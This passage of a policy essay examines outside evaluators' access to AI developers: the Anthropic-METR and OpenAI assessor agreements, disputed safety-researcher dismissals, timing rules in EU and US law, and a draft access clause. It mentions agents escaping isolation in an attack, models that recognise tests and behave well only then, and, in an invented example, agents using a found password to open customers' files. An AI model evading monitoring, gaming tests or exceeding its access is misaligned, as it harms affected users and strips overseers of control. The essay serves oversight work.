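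METR is the only evaluator in the top one of Anthropic's three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

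Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He still prefers the agreement to having none. His objection is fair, and METR could address it by stating in each report which parts of the company's work it didn't examine.

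### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made separate agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms.

| Agreement | Duration | Scope | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | CNA's report gives no end date | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
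| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others who approach it | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | A first phase covering one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | OpenAI's description of METR's access lists checkpoints and records, but no staff | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
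| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Pre-approved researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. This work may well make the models safer, but it resembles technical help more than an independent check.

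Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, and Apollo can still use what employees say to decide what to investigate. But an employee may know about something that left no record, and OpenAI could then keep the substance out of the report by declining to confirm it.

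The agreements cover more than the six-day Hugging Face inquiry did. Evaluators can now examine training data and intermediate checkpoints, which the July terms excluded. Apollo will study whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, much as it had proposed. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least how companies monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether models behave as intended. OpenAI's agreements cover model behavior and, partly, monitoring. None of the four focuses on security controls, even though the attack on Hugging Face began with agents that got around their isolation. OpenAI and METR have yet to settle the scope of a further assessment of monitoring.

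### "Employee-like access"

Critics compare the scheme with a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said none can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

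Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

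OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a company list of what assessors may receive depending on their task, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

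That is substantial access for a specific study, and a short pilot is a reasonable way to begin. But an employee can notice a problem in a conversation and follow it up with whoever knows most about it, whereas these assessors work within a scope that OpenAI agreed to beforehand. Such a scope is suitable for checking a claim the company has already made, but much less so for finding a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

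Publication can also come too late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out in September give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit. However, OpenAI could then release a model before outsiders learn of a known problem, so its agreement with the evaluator should limit the delay and let the evaluator warn a regulator or the company's board immediately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions.

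### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before announcing its scheme, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. According to his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

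Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, the three researchers said they feared the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking openly. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

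OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account the next day, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it announced the following month.

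OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Whatever the reason, an employee who knows that METR's main contact lost his job may hesitate to answer an evaluator's question. Access terms can reduce that fear by stating in writing what staff may share, naming someone to settle doubtful cases quickly, and protecting employees who follow the rules in good faith. Evaluators should also be able to interview staff without a manager present, as METR proposed on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement.

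## Deciding whether to fix access terms in advance

Most of OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators last a few months or cover a single training run, so the company will soon have to negotiate new ones. Until it does, evaluators won't know how long they will have access to the next model or which records they can see.

Access can also come after an incident, on terms agreed at the time, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Alternatively, a contract or law can fix the terms before anyone knows what an evaluator will find. Fixed terms can cover incidents as well as scheduled visits, provided they define an incident and set a deadline for letting evaluators in.

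### What fixed terms protect

A request for access is an accusation, which helps explain why no state is known to have asked for a challenge inspection. If evaluators come because the agreement requires it, nobody has to accuse the company. In the earlier example of a requester deciding whether to ask, a 28% chance of proving a violation was too low to justify a request. A visit required by the agreement would happen anyway and would still have a 28% chance of proving the violation.

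Fixing terms in advance also makes a company accept or reject questions before it knows the answers, so it can't bargain with knowledge that the evaluators lack. OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators agreed on their seven questions 16 days after the attack ended. By then OpenAI knew far more about the attack than the investigators did and could judge which questions would be awkward, whether or not it used that knowledge.

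When access is negotiated, offering evaluators too little time is a sign of a troubled model only if short windows are unusual. Suppose one model in ten has a serious problem that its developer suspects. Developers might offer a short window for 80% of these models and for 60% of the others, because most launches are rushed. A short window then raises the estimated chance of a problem only from 10% to 13%. If every company had instead promised 20 working days, and broke the promise for 30% of troubled models and 5% of the others, a short window would raise the estimate to 40%. The figures are invented, but they show that outsiders learn much more from a short window when it breaks a promise than when the company negotiated it.

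Evaluators also lose time when the launch date is fixed but the length of their access isn't. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. A company that allows four weeks while its rivals allow one may lose customers to them. A contract can't prevent this because it binds only the company that signs it, but a law can impose the same wait on every developer. The delay to launch should be shorter than the access period, since evaluators can start on an early checkpoint while the company finishes its own work.

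Equal access windows also make results easier to compare. If two identical models each succeed at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator with time for ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, while an evaluator with time for 100 has an 87% chance. The company that gave its evaluators more time would probably look more dangerous, and so be penalized for its openness.

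### Objections to fixed terms

A company that knows when evaluators are coming can prepare for them, so record reviews and interviews need dates the company can't predict. Advance notice matters less for tests of what a model can do, because the company chooses the launch date anyway and evaluators can keep their test questions secret.

Rules can also become outdated. American state laws identify the most advanced models by how much computing was used to train them, and more efficient training could put a dangerous model below the threshold. Nuclear inspectors waited 25 years for the additional protocol to fill the largest gaps in the standard safeguards agreement. An AI agreement can put the right of access in its main text and the numerical terms in an annex that both sides review every year. The old terms should apply until an independent referee approves new ones, so that a company can't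 escape a limit by refusing to discuss it.

The EU's code of practice handles ageing differently. It calls for "appropriate" access and defines this with phrases such as "best practice" and "the state of the art". Flexible phrases like these last longer than a number, but they give a company more room to argue about what access it must provide. Charnock and colleagues think the phrases need translating into specific kinds of access, and propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model but get little information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and adjust its training.

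Developers change their models often, and a four-week wait before every small correction would be unreasonable. It could also be dangerous if the correction closed a security hole. Charnock and colleagues suggest their lowest level of access for minor updates and deeper access for large jumps in ability. But somebody has to decide what is minor, and small changes can add up, as they may have in the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users. An agreement should therefore require measuring the total change since the last full test, and let a company release an urgent security fix first and have it tested afterwards.

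The shortage of evaluators is harder to answer. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify to conduct the audits that Illinois will require. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audits start in 2028, leaving the field roughly a year and a half to build expertise.

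If six developers each released four major models a year, and testing one model for one kind of danger took four people 20 working days, the testing would take 1,920 person-days a year, or about ten full-time evaluators. Covering five kinds of danger would take about 50. But if four developers each released a model in the same month, testing them would take 80 evaluators at once. Fixed terms create this demand, but they also make it predictable enough for evaluators to hire and train people in advance. Until they have done so, the full window should go to the most capable models.

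Wider access creates more opportunities for leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

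These risks are real, but they have more to do with how a company gives access than with when it agrees to give it. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls such as limiting each evaluator to what the task requires and ending access on a set date. A company can build and test these controls in advance if it knows what access it will have to provide. It is more likely to make a mistake if it has to set up accounts for unfamiliar evaluators in the week of a launch.

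Finally, companies may share less under a rule than they would voluntarily. The legal minimum can become the most that anyone offers, and lawyers may tell staff to answer only what the rule requires. No law of this kind has operated long enough to test this prediction, but it is plausible because Anthropic's agreement with METR already goes further than any American state law, and South Africa showed the IAEA far more than it had to. The best answer is to treat fixed terms as a minimum and give companies a reason to exceed it. California has a mild incentive of this kind. Under a new state law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a claim of harm from an AI system can consider the fact that the system went through a recognised audit, although the audit doesn't decide the case.

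### Fixing the right but hiding some of the dates

A middle position is to fix the right of access, the minimum window and the deadlines, but keep the timing of some visits unpredictable to the company. Evaluators test the model in an announced window before release and check records on dates drawn by lot.

By the formula for random visits, two surprise checks a year have only a 17% chance of catching a violation if the company keeps its logs for one month, and a 77% chance if it keeps them for six. An agreement that promises surprise visits should therefore also stop the company from deleting its logs every 30 days.

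Surprise checks can also produce evidence that a release test can't. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did. Evaluators who draw a random sample of transcripts from the previous month's ordinary work can see how the model behaved when neither it nor the staff had any particular reason to expect an examination. The sample won't show abilities that nobody asked the model to use, so release tests are still needed.

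Unpredictable visits could bring back suspicion, because staff may wonder why the evaluators came that day. Drawing the dates by lot solves this only if the company believes the draw was honest. The evaluators could draw the year's dates in January and give an outsider a hash of the list combined with a random string. In December they would reveal the list and the string, and the company could confirm that the dates were fixed in January, not chosen later because of a rumour.

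The burden on the company depends on whether evaluators are embedded or visiting. An embedded evaluator with an account can open a log on any day without anyone rearranging their work. For visitors, the company must keep trained staff on call. It may also have a good reason to postpone a visit, such as an intrusion that its security team is still fighting. The agreement could allow one postponement of up to 48 hours, with deletion suspended in the meantime.

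This arrangement is better than a fully announced schedule wherever the company could remove the evidence, and it adds little burden. It would not improve a test of a model's abilities, because the company has to prepare the access and already knows the date.

### What current rules say about timing

The European Union has the strongest power to demand access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk. A warning from the EU's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation. The office may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these demands with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

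Article 92 doesn't set a fixed number of days for access or tie access to a release. Each request carries its own deadline, and the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first, which gives the company warning. The accompanying code of practice does cover the period before release, and its benchmark for most evaluations is 20 working days. But companies choose whether to sign the code, and it excuses a signatory that searched early and couldn't find a qualified outside evaluator.

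California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main duties of California's SB 53 are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, available on Public.Law. The other two laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

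| Rule | Before release | After an incident | On a calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No set window | The AI Office can demand access and sets the deadline | No set visits |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators, with at least 20 working days for most tests | The company reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No set visits |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company publishes a report by release day; no right of access | The company reports within 15 days | The company summarises its assessments of internal-use risks every three months |
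| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | The company reports within 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois act, in stages from January 2027 | As in California | The company reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No right of access | No right of access | No audits required; rules for auditors due in 2028 and 2029 |
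| White House Accord (voluntary) | No enforceable right | No enforceable right | No enforceable right |

*In all three states, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the authorities within 24 hours.*

The state laws mostly specify when companies must report, with few rules on when they must give anyone access. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. None of the three laws requires the developer to give evaluators a minimum number of days of access, and it could apparently report that they weren't involved at all. In New York and Illinois, giving a model to evaluators doesn't count as deploying it, so early access wouldn't trigger the developer's reporting duties sooner.

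A developer's own promises can fill part of this gap. Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that wrote a 20-day window into its framework would break the law if it then allowed only five days. However, it can change the framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, so it might shorten the window and release the model before explaining the change.

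After an incident, the government gets a short statement written by the company, and investigators get no right to enter. The definition of an incident is also narrow. New York and Illinois list four kinds, and three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so it could have counted only under the fourth. Lawyers could dispute whether it fits, since the investigators found that the agents got around their isolation but rarely tried to deceive humans.

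Of the three states, only Illinois provides a right of entry. Every year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and reporting duties, which is different from testing a model. The act sets no date within the year, so the company can choose a quiet month, and the auditor may arrive long after a release. The audit section requires the company to keep reports and unredacted documents for years, but doesn't mention the logs an auditor would need to check them against.

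The company may also require auditors to read documents on its premises without taking notes or making copies. That protects secrets, but nobody could check a thousand transcripts from memory, so the contract should at least let auditors keep notes in a locked room on site. State officials receive a redacted report and, according to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, have no explicit right to the full version. The largest fine is $3 million, at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

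California's two newer laws regulate auditors but do not require any audits. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The state must publish criteria for approved assessors by January 2028, but the law expressly does not require developers to hire one. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must also open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits that bill covers. These rules could make auditors more trustworthy, and other states could rely on them, but an evaluator can't use either law to obtain access.

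At the federal level, access remains voluntary. Latham & Watkins report that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which AP described as a promise to police themselves. It provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but no court can enforce it. DLA Piper also mentions a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, in connection with independent audits. It creates no duties, and its sponsors can still rewrite or drop it.

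A federal law could eventually replace parts of the state rules. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard also requires substantially equivalent outside audits. New York requires the federal standard to include equivalent incident reporting but has no such condition for audits.

### A draft clause

None of these rules combines a minimum window before release with quick access after an incident and unannounced checks in between, but a contract could. The clause below is a starting point, with numbers that suit a large developer and an evaluator it already knows.

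| Part | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The evaluator may examine a model before its release or first serious internal use, whichever is earlier; after any incident in which a model acted outside its authorised limits; and on two dates a year drawn by lot. | Companies often use models internally before release. An incident counts even if nobody was hurt. |
| Notice | The company gives ten working days' notice of a new model. The evaluator gives 24 hours' notice of any other visit. | Evaluators need time to assemble a team. The company needs a day to find the right staff and protect unrelated secrets. |
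| Minimum days | The evaluator has 20 working days with a new model, reports by day 14 and tests the final version for three days. After an incident it has ten working days, or 20 if records are missing. If the company causes a delay, the release moves by the same number of days. | The company can't recover lost time by cutting the tests short. |
| Deletion hold | When the evaluator gives notice of an incident visit or a random visit, the company stops deleting relevant records and encryption keys within one hour, for 30 days. It lists the records, with fingerprints, within 24 hours. | Staff can delete files much faster than two sides can agree on access. |
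| Dispute deadline | A referee named in this agreement settles any dispute over access within 72 hours. If the referee misses the deadline, the evaluator gets access. | Stalling no longer helps the company. |
| Refusal | If the company still refuses 24 hours later, it may not release the model or widen its internal use until it complies. The evaluator may tell regulators and the public that it refused. | Refusal has a cost even if nobody can prove a violation. |
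| Limits | The evaluator's report lists what it requested, what it received and when, and what it could not examine. The company may disguise secret names in this list but may not remove entries. | Readers can see how much a clean result is worth. |

Access goes ahead by default, as it does in a challenge inspection but not under the Iran deal's 24-day procedure. The referee needs a deputy, and neither side should be able to replace the referee or the deputy during a dispute.

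Any contract is weakest at dealing with refusal. If the company released the model anyway, the evaluator would have to ask a court to stop it, and the model could be on the market before a judge considered the request. The right to publish the refusal would probably have more effect. A legislature could do better by writing the same clause into law and giving a regulator the power to stop the release.

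A separate schedule should define which updates are minor. It could allow three days for those, as long as the total change since the last full test stays within an agreed limit.

### The clause in use

Alder, an invented company, is about to release a new model. It already uses the model to run software agents for its own staff and deletes the agents' logs after 30 days. The evaluators examined the model before that internal use began, and Alder has agreed to give them a second full window of access before the public release.

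| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | The evaluators start their 20 days with the model. Alder plans to release it on the Monday after they finish. |
| 6 (Monday) | At 10:00 a web-hosting firm reports that an Alder agent opened its customers' files 26 days ago. The evaluators give notice of an incident visit, and Alder stops deletion by 11:00. |
| 7 (Tuesday) | Alder lists the records and lets the evaluators in by 10:00. It hands over the transcripts from the day of the intrusion but withholds those from other days, because they would reveal an unannounced product. At noon the evaluators go to the referee. |
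| 10 (Friday) | Just before noon, the referee orders access with the product's name covered. Without the hold, Alder's system would have deleted the logs from the day of the intrusion today. |
| 11–13 | The evaluators pick 100 entries at random from the hosting firm's own log and trace 91 to Alder's transcripts. The other nine lead to a second agent that Alder had left off its list. Alder finds the missing transcripts. |
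| 14 (Thursday) | The evaluators report that both agents used a password that one of them had found in an old file. In tests, the new model does the same. |
| 15–18 | Alder retrains the model and improves its monitoring. It delivers the final version at the end of day 18, one day late. |
| 19–21 | The evaluators test the final version for three days and find that it no longer uses the password. Alder releases it on Tuesday, a day later than planned. |

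If Alder and the evaluators had started negotiating terms on day 6 and taken only a week, they would have finished three days after the key logs disappeared. The drawbacks of the fixed terms for Alder were a one-day delay, which it caused itself, and one product name it had to hide.

The evaluators' report still has a gap because, when Alder stopped deleting its logs, they went back only four days before the intrusion. The evaluators can't tell from the logs whether the agents had visited the hosting firm earlier. They list this among the report's limits and suggest that the hosting firm search its own records.

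The result also depended on Alder obeying the hold. If someone at Alder had deleted the logs at 10:30, the hosting firm's log would still have shown what the agents opened, but the evaluators might never have learned where the password came from. If the hosting firm had written five days later, Alder's system would already have deleted the logs from the day of the intrusion. A company that signs this clause should therefore also keep its agents' logs for much longer than 30 days.
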